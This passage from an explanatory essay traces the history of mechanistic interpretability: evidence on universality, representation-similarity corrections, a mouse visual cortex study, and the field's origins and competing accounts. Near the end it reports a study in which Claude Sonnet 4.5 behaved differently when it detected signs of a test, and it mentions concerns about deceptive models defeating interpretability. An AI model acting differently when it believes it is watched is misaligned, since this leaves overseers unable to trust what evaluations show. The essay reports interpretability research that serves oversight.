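The reconstruction scores are weaker evidence than they look, because a high score does not show that the same features are active. In the bracket models, the autoencoder explained 98–99% of the variance in the rotated activations, but it also explained 94–98% of the variance in random noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations. McCann tested for shared features more directly by running one autoencoder on both Pythia models and checking whether each feature activated on the same tokens. Before the rotation, at most 8% of features had a correlation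 above 0.5. Afterwards, between 15% and 51% did, depending on the layer. The rotation helps, but in most layers at least half of the features still lack a good match.

Another of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with the rotation account. In the Pythia models, the dictionary directions of separately trained autoencoders matched closely without any correction, with an average cosine similarity above 0.9 in the middle layers (1 means identical directions). But McCann also found that the rotations between models looked completely random, and a random rotation of a 512-dimensional space should leave even the best match among a few thousand directions with a similarity below about 0.2. McCann's explanation is that the part of the autoencoder that reads activations is in the wrong coordinates. However, the dictionary has to rebuild activations in those same coordinates, so it should have rotated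 too.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Other researchers compare whole layers instead of single features. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that as networks grow, their representations become more alike and approach a shared statistical model of reality, even if the networks are trained on different kinds of data, such as images and text. As evidence, they showed images to vision models and matching texts to language models, and found that more capable language models organised the material more like the vision models did.

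There are two main ways to measure such similarity. A global measure, such as centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares the overall pattern of similarities among all inputs. A local measure compares only each input's nearest neighbours. For example, it might count how many of the ten images closest to a given image in the vision model have texts among the ten closest to that image's text in the language model.

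Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger models can get higher similarity scores for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. One reason is that their layers are wider. With 1,024 pairs of images and texts and layers of up to about 8,000 neurons, CKA scores are considerable even between unrelated sets of random numbers. The other reason is that larger models have more layers. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper models have more chances of a high score.

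Their remedy was to shuffle the texts so that they no longer matched the images, and then repeat the whole analysis many times, including the search for the best pair of layers. This shows what scores arise by chance. If τ is the score that only about 5% of the shuffled runs exceed, an observed score s becomes

max(0, (s − τ)/(1 − τ)).

An observed score of 0.6 with a chance threshold of 0.5, for example, becomes 0.2.

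Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. When they measured similarity with CKA, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45, and the upward trend largely disappeared. When they measured similarity by shared neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. More capable language models were thus more like vision models in which items they represent as close to each other, but not in how close those items are. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which networks converge only on local neighbourhoods.

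Even that agreement may be fairly coarse. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports that the overlap between neighbours falls as the set of images and texts grows. In a small set, the nearest neighbours of a dog photograph may be other animals, while in a large one the models must agree about which dogs are most alike. Vision and language models agreed on broad categories almost as well as two models of the same kind did, but agreed less on the ordering within a category. Among recent models, better language models also no longer matched vision models more closely.

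None of these measures would meet the standard the Clarity team set in 2020, because two networks could both place dogs near wolves for different reasons, one because of their fur and the other because of their bodies. Barez and colleagues judge that recurring features, circuits and attention patterns support weak universality. They find less support for strong universality, for which the evidence comes mostly from similarity measures that recent studies have shown to be fragile.

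### A prediction about animal brains

*Zoom In* also proposed a biological test of universality. If neuroscientists found a feature in an animal that was previously known only from artificial networks, that would be "extremely strong evidence" for universality. Curve detectors would not qualify because neuroscientists already believed that brains contain them. Some neuroscientists had suggested high-low frequency detectors to the team as a candidate.

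In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (2026), Ding, Tran and colleagues described mouse neurons that closely resemble them. They showed 5,100 photographs to awake mice and recorded neurons in the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process what the eyes see. Overnight they trained an artificial network to predict each neuron's responses, then used it to generate 20 images per neuron that differed as much as possible but should all produce a strong response. The next day they showed the mice these images and recorded the same neurons. On average, a neuron responded to its 20 images about 75% as strongly as to its single best image.

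For many neurons, the generated images had one part that always contained the same pattern and another that could contain any patch of a particular texture. Images that the researchers built with this structure produced 86% of the response to the original generated images. Images made entirely of texture produced only 31%, so the division into two parts matters. In a random sample of 1,200 neurons, about 77% preferred finer detail in the textured part than in the fixed part. Ding and colleagues suggest that such neurons help to find the boundaries of objects, the same role the Clarity team proposed for high-low frequency detectors.

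The match is not exact. The mouse neurons respond to a specific pattern on one side and a specific texture on the other, but the team described its detectors only in terms of coarse and fine detail. The tests of which boundaries the neurons prefer also relied on the artificial network's predictions instead of recordings from the mice. The two lines of research were not entirely separate either. Sophia Sanborn, who co-wrote the study, is among the people *Zoom In* thanks for discussing its connections with neuroscience.

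Even so, the study comes close to the result that Olah and colleagues hoped for, and it is stronger evidence for universality than finding the same detector in another image network. Mouse brains and image classifiers differ greatly in structure and learn in different ways, but both have to find objects in natural scenes. However, the finding concerns an early stage of vision, where the case for universality was already strongest.

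## How the name spread, and how much of the agenda began with the team

### Who first used the phrase

Olah has confirmed more than once that he coined the name "mechanistic interpretability". Saphra and Wiegreffe place its first public use in the Circuits thread, but the passage they quote, from the author contributions note at the end of *Zoom In*, contains only the words "mechanistic implementations". Wiegreffe (2024), in slides for a talk on the same history, dates the term to March 2020, when *Zoom In* appeared, but the full phrase is not in that article. It is also missing from two of the last articles in the thread, *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) and *Branch Specialization* (Voss and colleagues, 2021), so if it appeared in the thread at all, it was in one of the other six articles.

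The idea behind the name is easier to trace. Programmers write source code, which a compiler turns into a binary, a long list of instructions for the machine. Reverse engineering a program means working back from the binary to something a person can read. In February 2021, Voss and colleagues on the Clarity team compared understanding a neural network to reverse engineering a program, with the weights as the compiled instructions. In December 2021, researchers who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic used the same comparison in the first explicit definition of mechanistic interpretability: "attempting to reverse engineer the detailed computations performed by Transformers".

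Olah (2023) pointed out a limit of the comparison himself in *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*. A network never had any source code, because training goes straight from an objective to a set of weights. The researcher therefore has to produce a readable version with no original to check it against.

### From forums to conferences

Olah left OpenAI with Dario Amodei and others to found Anthropic. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei recalls that they made interpretability central to the new company and redirected the research towards language models. Neel Nanda then did much to spread the subject beyond Anthropic. On the AI safety podcast AXRP, Filan (2023) introduced him as a former colleague of Olah's who had left to do independent research and write material for newcomers. His guide *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*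 defines the field as reverse engineering networks "from the learned weights down to human-interpretable algorithms".

Until the middle of 2023, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe, most of this research appeared on blogs and forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, in chat groups, or at invitation-only workshops. Many of the newcomers had no background in language research or even in machine learning, and came because they feared that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. A training programme called MATS became one of their main routes into the field. Some of them argued against publishing at all, because they thought a better understanding of models could speed up dangerous capabilities. Papers at academic conferences followed, and in 2024 the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) hosted a workshop on mechanistic interpretability.

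By 2025 the name had spread well beyond the people who had worked with Olah. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) had contributors from nearly twenty organisations, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, MIT, Harvard and the safety group Apollo Research. One contributor, Tom McGrath, was at DeepMind in 2020 when he pointed out to the Clarity team that interpretability resembled the fields Kuhn described as lacking a paradigm. He has since moved to Goodfire, an interpretability company. OpenAI also continued the work after Olah left, and Gao and colleagues there call finding understandable circuits in language models "a central goal" of mechanistic interpretability.

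The number of papers on mechanistic interpretability has grown rapidly from a very small base. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, labelled the topics of 80,814 papers from five large AI conferences. They found 13 papers on the topic in 2023, 27 in 2024 and 100 in 2025, the last spread over three of the five conferences. The conferences grew by 38% in 2025, but the topic's share of all papers still rose from about 0.19% to 0.51%. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, searched Web of Science for "mechanistic interpretability" and found 3 publications from 2022, 9 from 2023 and 23 from 2024. The older phrase "explainable artificial intelligence" returned 1,963 for 2024.

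Both counts include only papers that use the name, so they omit forum posts and papers that avoid it. They would also show growth if researchers gave the new name to an old line of work.

### Four meanings of one name

Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four meanings of "mechanistic interpretability". In 2022, Meng and colleagues published ROME, a method that illustrates the differences. They used activation patching (copying activations from one run of a model into another) to find where a language model stores a fact, then edited the model to change that fact.

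| Meaning | What it covers | Does ROME count? |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Research that finds causal mechanisms inside a model | Yes |
| Broad technical | Any research that describes a model's internals | Yes |
| Narrow cultural | Research by the community that grew up around the name | No, according to Nanda in 2022 |
| Broad cultural | All interpretability research, especially on language models | Yes |

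Nanda's 2022 guide credited the ROME paper with activation patching and counted the technique as mechanistic interpretability, but put ROME outside the field. The guide gave no strict technical definition of the field and described it as distinct in its culture and "research taste". Conversely, a study from inside the community that only correlates activations with inputs belongs to the field culturally but does not meet the narrow technical definition.

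Some researchers want an even stricter technical meaning, under which an explanation must cover the whole causal path from input to output. The work on induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence, would not meet this standard. It explains how the model finds the earlier occurrence, but not how it recognises that the text is repeating or how it turns what it finds into a prediction.

The broad technical meaning probably arose because nobody can reverse engineer a network without first inspecting it, and people then began to count inspection alone as mechanistic interpretability. The term lost the contrast with saliency methods that Olah had coined it to make. Researchers in the field now use gradients to estimate which parts of a model matter, which is the principle behind the simplest saliency maps. Sharkey and colleagues restore some of the contrast by defining mechanistic interpretability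 as the study of how a model solves a general class of problems, whereas saliency methods aim to explain why it made a particular decision. This definition is close to Olah's original purpose and does not depend on who did the research.

### What the team added to older research

The team's best claim to originality is its work on interpreting weights. Voss and colleagues wrote in *Visualizing Weights* that, as far as they knew, nobody before the Circuits project had mapped the weights between hidden layers to meaningful algorithms. They acknowledged that researchers had sometimes worked through the weights of toy networks by hand. Saphra and Wiegreffe agree that the approach was new in computer vision.

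Researchers were already trying to turn trained networks into explicit procedures in the 1990s, when Giles, Omlin and colleagues extracted finite-state automata from recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time. A finite-state automaton is a set of states with rules for moving between them. For example, an automaton that checks whether a string of digits contains an even number of 1s needs two states, "even so far" and "odd so far", and switches between them whenever it reads a 1. Barez and colleagues see a resemblance between this work and the modern search for circuits in language models. The aim is similar, but an automaton is a separate model of the whole network, whereas a circuit in the 2020 sense is made of a few of the network's own neurons and weights and explains only that part.

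Superposition is partly the team's own idea. Geoffrey Hinton had argued in 1981 that a network's representations need not correspond to single neurons, and by 1986 he and others were discussing concepts spread over many units. The Clarity team added the name that the field now uses and an explanation of why a network would spread a car feature over several neurons when one neuron already represented it. After the move to Anthropic, Olah and his colleagues tested that explanation in toy models in 2022 by varying how often each feature was present. A model stored only as many features as it had dimensions when every feature was always present, but it fitted five features into two dimensions when features were rare and so unlikely to interfere with each other. In the 2023 talk, Olah said that the field's value for safety would increasingly depend on solving superposition.

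Polysemantic neurons were known before the Clarity team's work in 2020. Sharkey and colleagues cite reports of them in artificial networks from 2015 and 2016, and comparable findings in animal brains from 2007 onwards. Even the team's own example, a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and car fronts, comes from *Feature Visualization*, a 2017 article by Olah and two colleagues. In 2020 the team explained why these neurons make weights so hard to read, which made them a central problem for anyone who wanted to study circuits.

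The most popular solution, the sparse autoencoder, came from outside the team. It builds on sparse coding, which the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field used in 1996 to describe images as combinations of a few elements from a learned dictionary. Amodei calls sparse autoencoders an existing technique from signal processing and says that Anthropic applied them to language models in parallel with others. Language researchers had also used sparse codes since at least 2018. The Clarity team had some contact with this tradition, since *Zoom In* thanks Olshausen for his comments. But when the article discusses remedies for polysemantic neurons, it points to research on "disentangling representations", a related problem in models that generate data.

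Causal intervention on activations also has a separate origin. Two groups, led by Jesse Vig and Atticus Geiger, applied it to language models in 2020, the same year as *Zoom In*. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka list both studies among the field's milestones. Vig's group adapted causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate step. Suppose changing one word in a prompt lowers the probability of an answer by 40 percentage points. A researcher then restores the original word but gives one neuron the activation it had with the changed word. If the probability still falls by 10 points, about a quarter of the effect passes through that neuron. The Clarity team also tested its circuits by altering them, but the activation patching that researchers now use to find circuits in language models comes from the work of Vig's and Geiger's groups.

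Probing also began outside the team. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech, from a layer's activations. If it succeeds, the layer contains the information, although the network may never use it. Language researchers popularised the method from about 2015. By 2019 they had found that many probes seemed to extract more from random representations than from trained ones. Tests with random weights had already exposed a similar problem in saliency maps. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability later adopted probing, and critics say that much of their work with it also lacks causal evidence.

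### Competing accounts of the field's history

Amodei describes the field as growing out of Olah's work, with each step addressing a problem left by the previous one. Research on image networks found neurons with clear meanings and the connections between them. In language models, most neurons turned out to represent mixtures of concepts, so researchers used sparse autoencoders to separate them and found more than 30 million features in one commercial model. They then traced how features influence one another. For example, when a model names the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, which helps activate "Austin".

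Amodei is an interested party, as a co-founder of Anthropic and a friend of Olah's, and admits that personal experience has influenced the account. But Barez and colleagues, who have less at stake and mostly work at universities, also write that Olah's early articles and the Circuits programme laid the foundation of the modern field, even though they trace its history back to the 1980s and earlier. A more serious problem is that Amodei's first period, from 2014 to 2020, includes Olah's years at Google, so some of the credit belongs to Olah's earlier work and not to the Clarity team.

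The claim that the agenda began with the Clarity team is harder to defend for language models. Language researchers had found neurons that tracked quotation marks and brackets by 2015, and had linked attention heads to grammar by 2019, partly through causal tests. They had held their own interpretability workshop, BlackboxNLP, since 2018. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that mechanistic interpretability continued the goals and methods of this research when it moved into language in 2021, but that its researchers did not engage with the people already doing it. Some of those people complained in public. Jacob Andreas joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again", and Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, wrote in 2023 that one paper had failed to engage with "a large body of work" from roughly the previous five years.

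These were remarks on social media, and the paper Belinkov criticised came from a different group. The remarks apply more to the community that formed around the name than to the Clarity team, whose own articles were about vision.

Saphra and Wiegreffe, who both published in the older community, also answer this criticism. They credit the newcomers with the field's new popularity, and note that charities concerned with AI risk have given millions of dollars in grants. The newcomers also asked some new questions. Earlier studies had described single attention heads that behaved predictably, whereas the work on induction heads explained how two heads act together. The money and attention also led researchers from the older community to start calling their own work mechanistic.

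Others could argue that the field has moved on from the 2020 programme. Barez and colleagues describe six orientations in current research, and only one, which they call ambitious, aims at a complete account of a model's mechanisms. Two others study training. Developmental research explains how structures form, and "interpretability across time" aims to predict and change what a model will learn. Introspective research trains models to report on their own workings, and automated research uses AI systems to do the analysis.

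The sharpest break is the pragmatic orientation, which Nanda, by then at Google DeepMind, set out with colleagues in 2025. As Barez and colleagues summarise it, researchers should choose tasks on today's models that stand in for the safety problems of future ones, and then use whatever method works, even if it doesn't involve examining the model's internals. Their main example is a study of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model that behaved differently when it detected signs of a test. Researchers used a direction they found in its activations to suppress this awareness, and then examined how the model behaved. They did not fully explain how the model recognises a test, because their purpose did not require it. Nanda's glossary had defined the field as working from a model's weights to its algorithms, and he had done much to spread that view, so this is a considerable change of position.

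The change is still only a partial break with the Clarity team. The study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 relied on a meaningful direction in a layer's activations, and the first claim of *Zoom In* is that such directions exist. The pragmatic approach no longer requires researchers to trace the weights that produce and use such a direction.

The ambitious orientation keeps that aim. Leo Gao of OpenAI argued for it in 2025, saying that partial understanding cannot rule out hidden failures or deception. He proposed starting with loose tests of whether an explanation is faithful to the model and making them stricter as methods improve, and he conceded that current tools fall far short. Based on judgement rather than measurement, Barez and colleagues rate this approach as slow and hard to scale, but harder for a deceptive model to defeat than the pragmatic one.

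Researchers publishing in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits series also still hold the ambitious hope. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, published in 2026, opens with the aim of reading a network "the way we read a computer program", starting from its weights. The first obstacle it names is polysemantic neurons, the same obstacle the Clarity team described in 2020.
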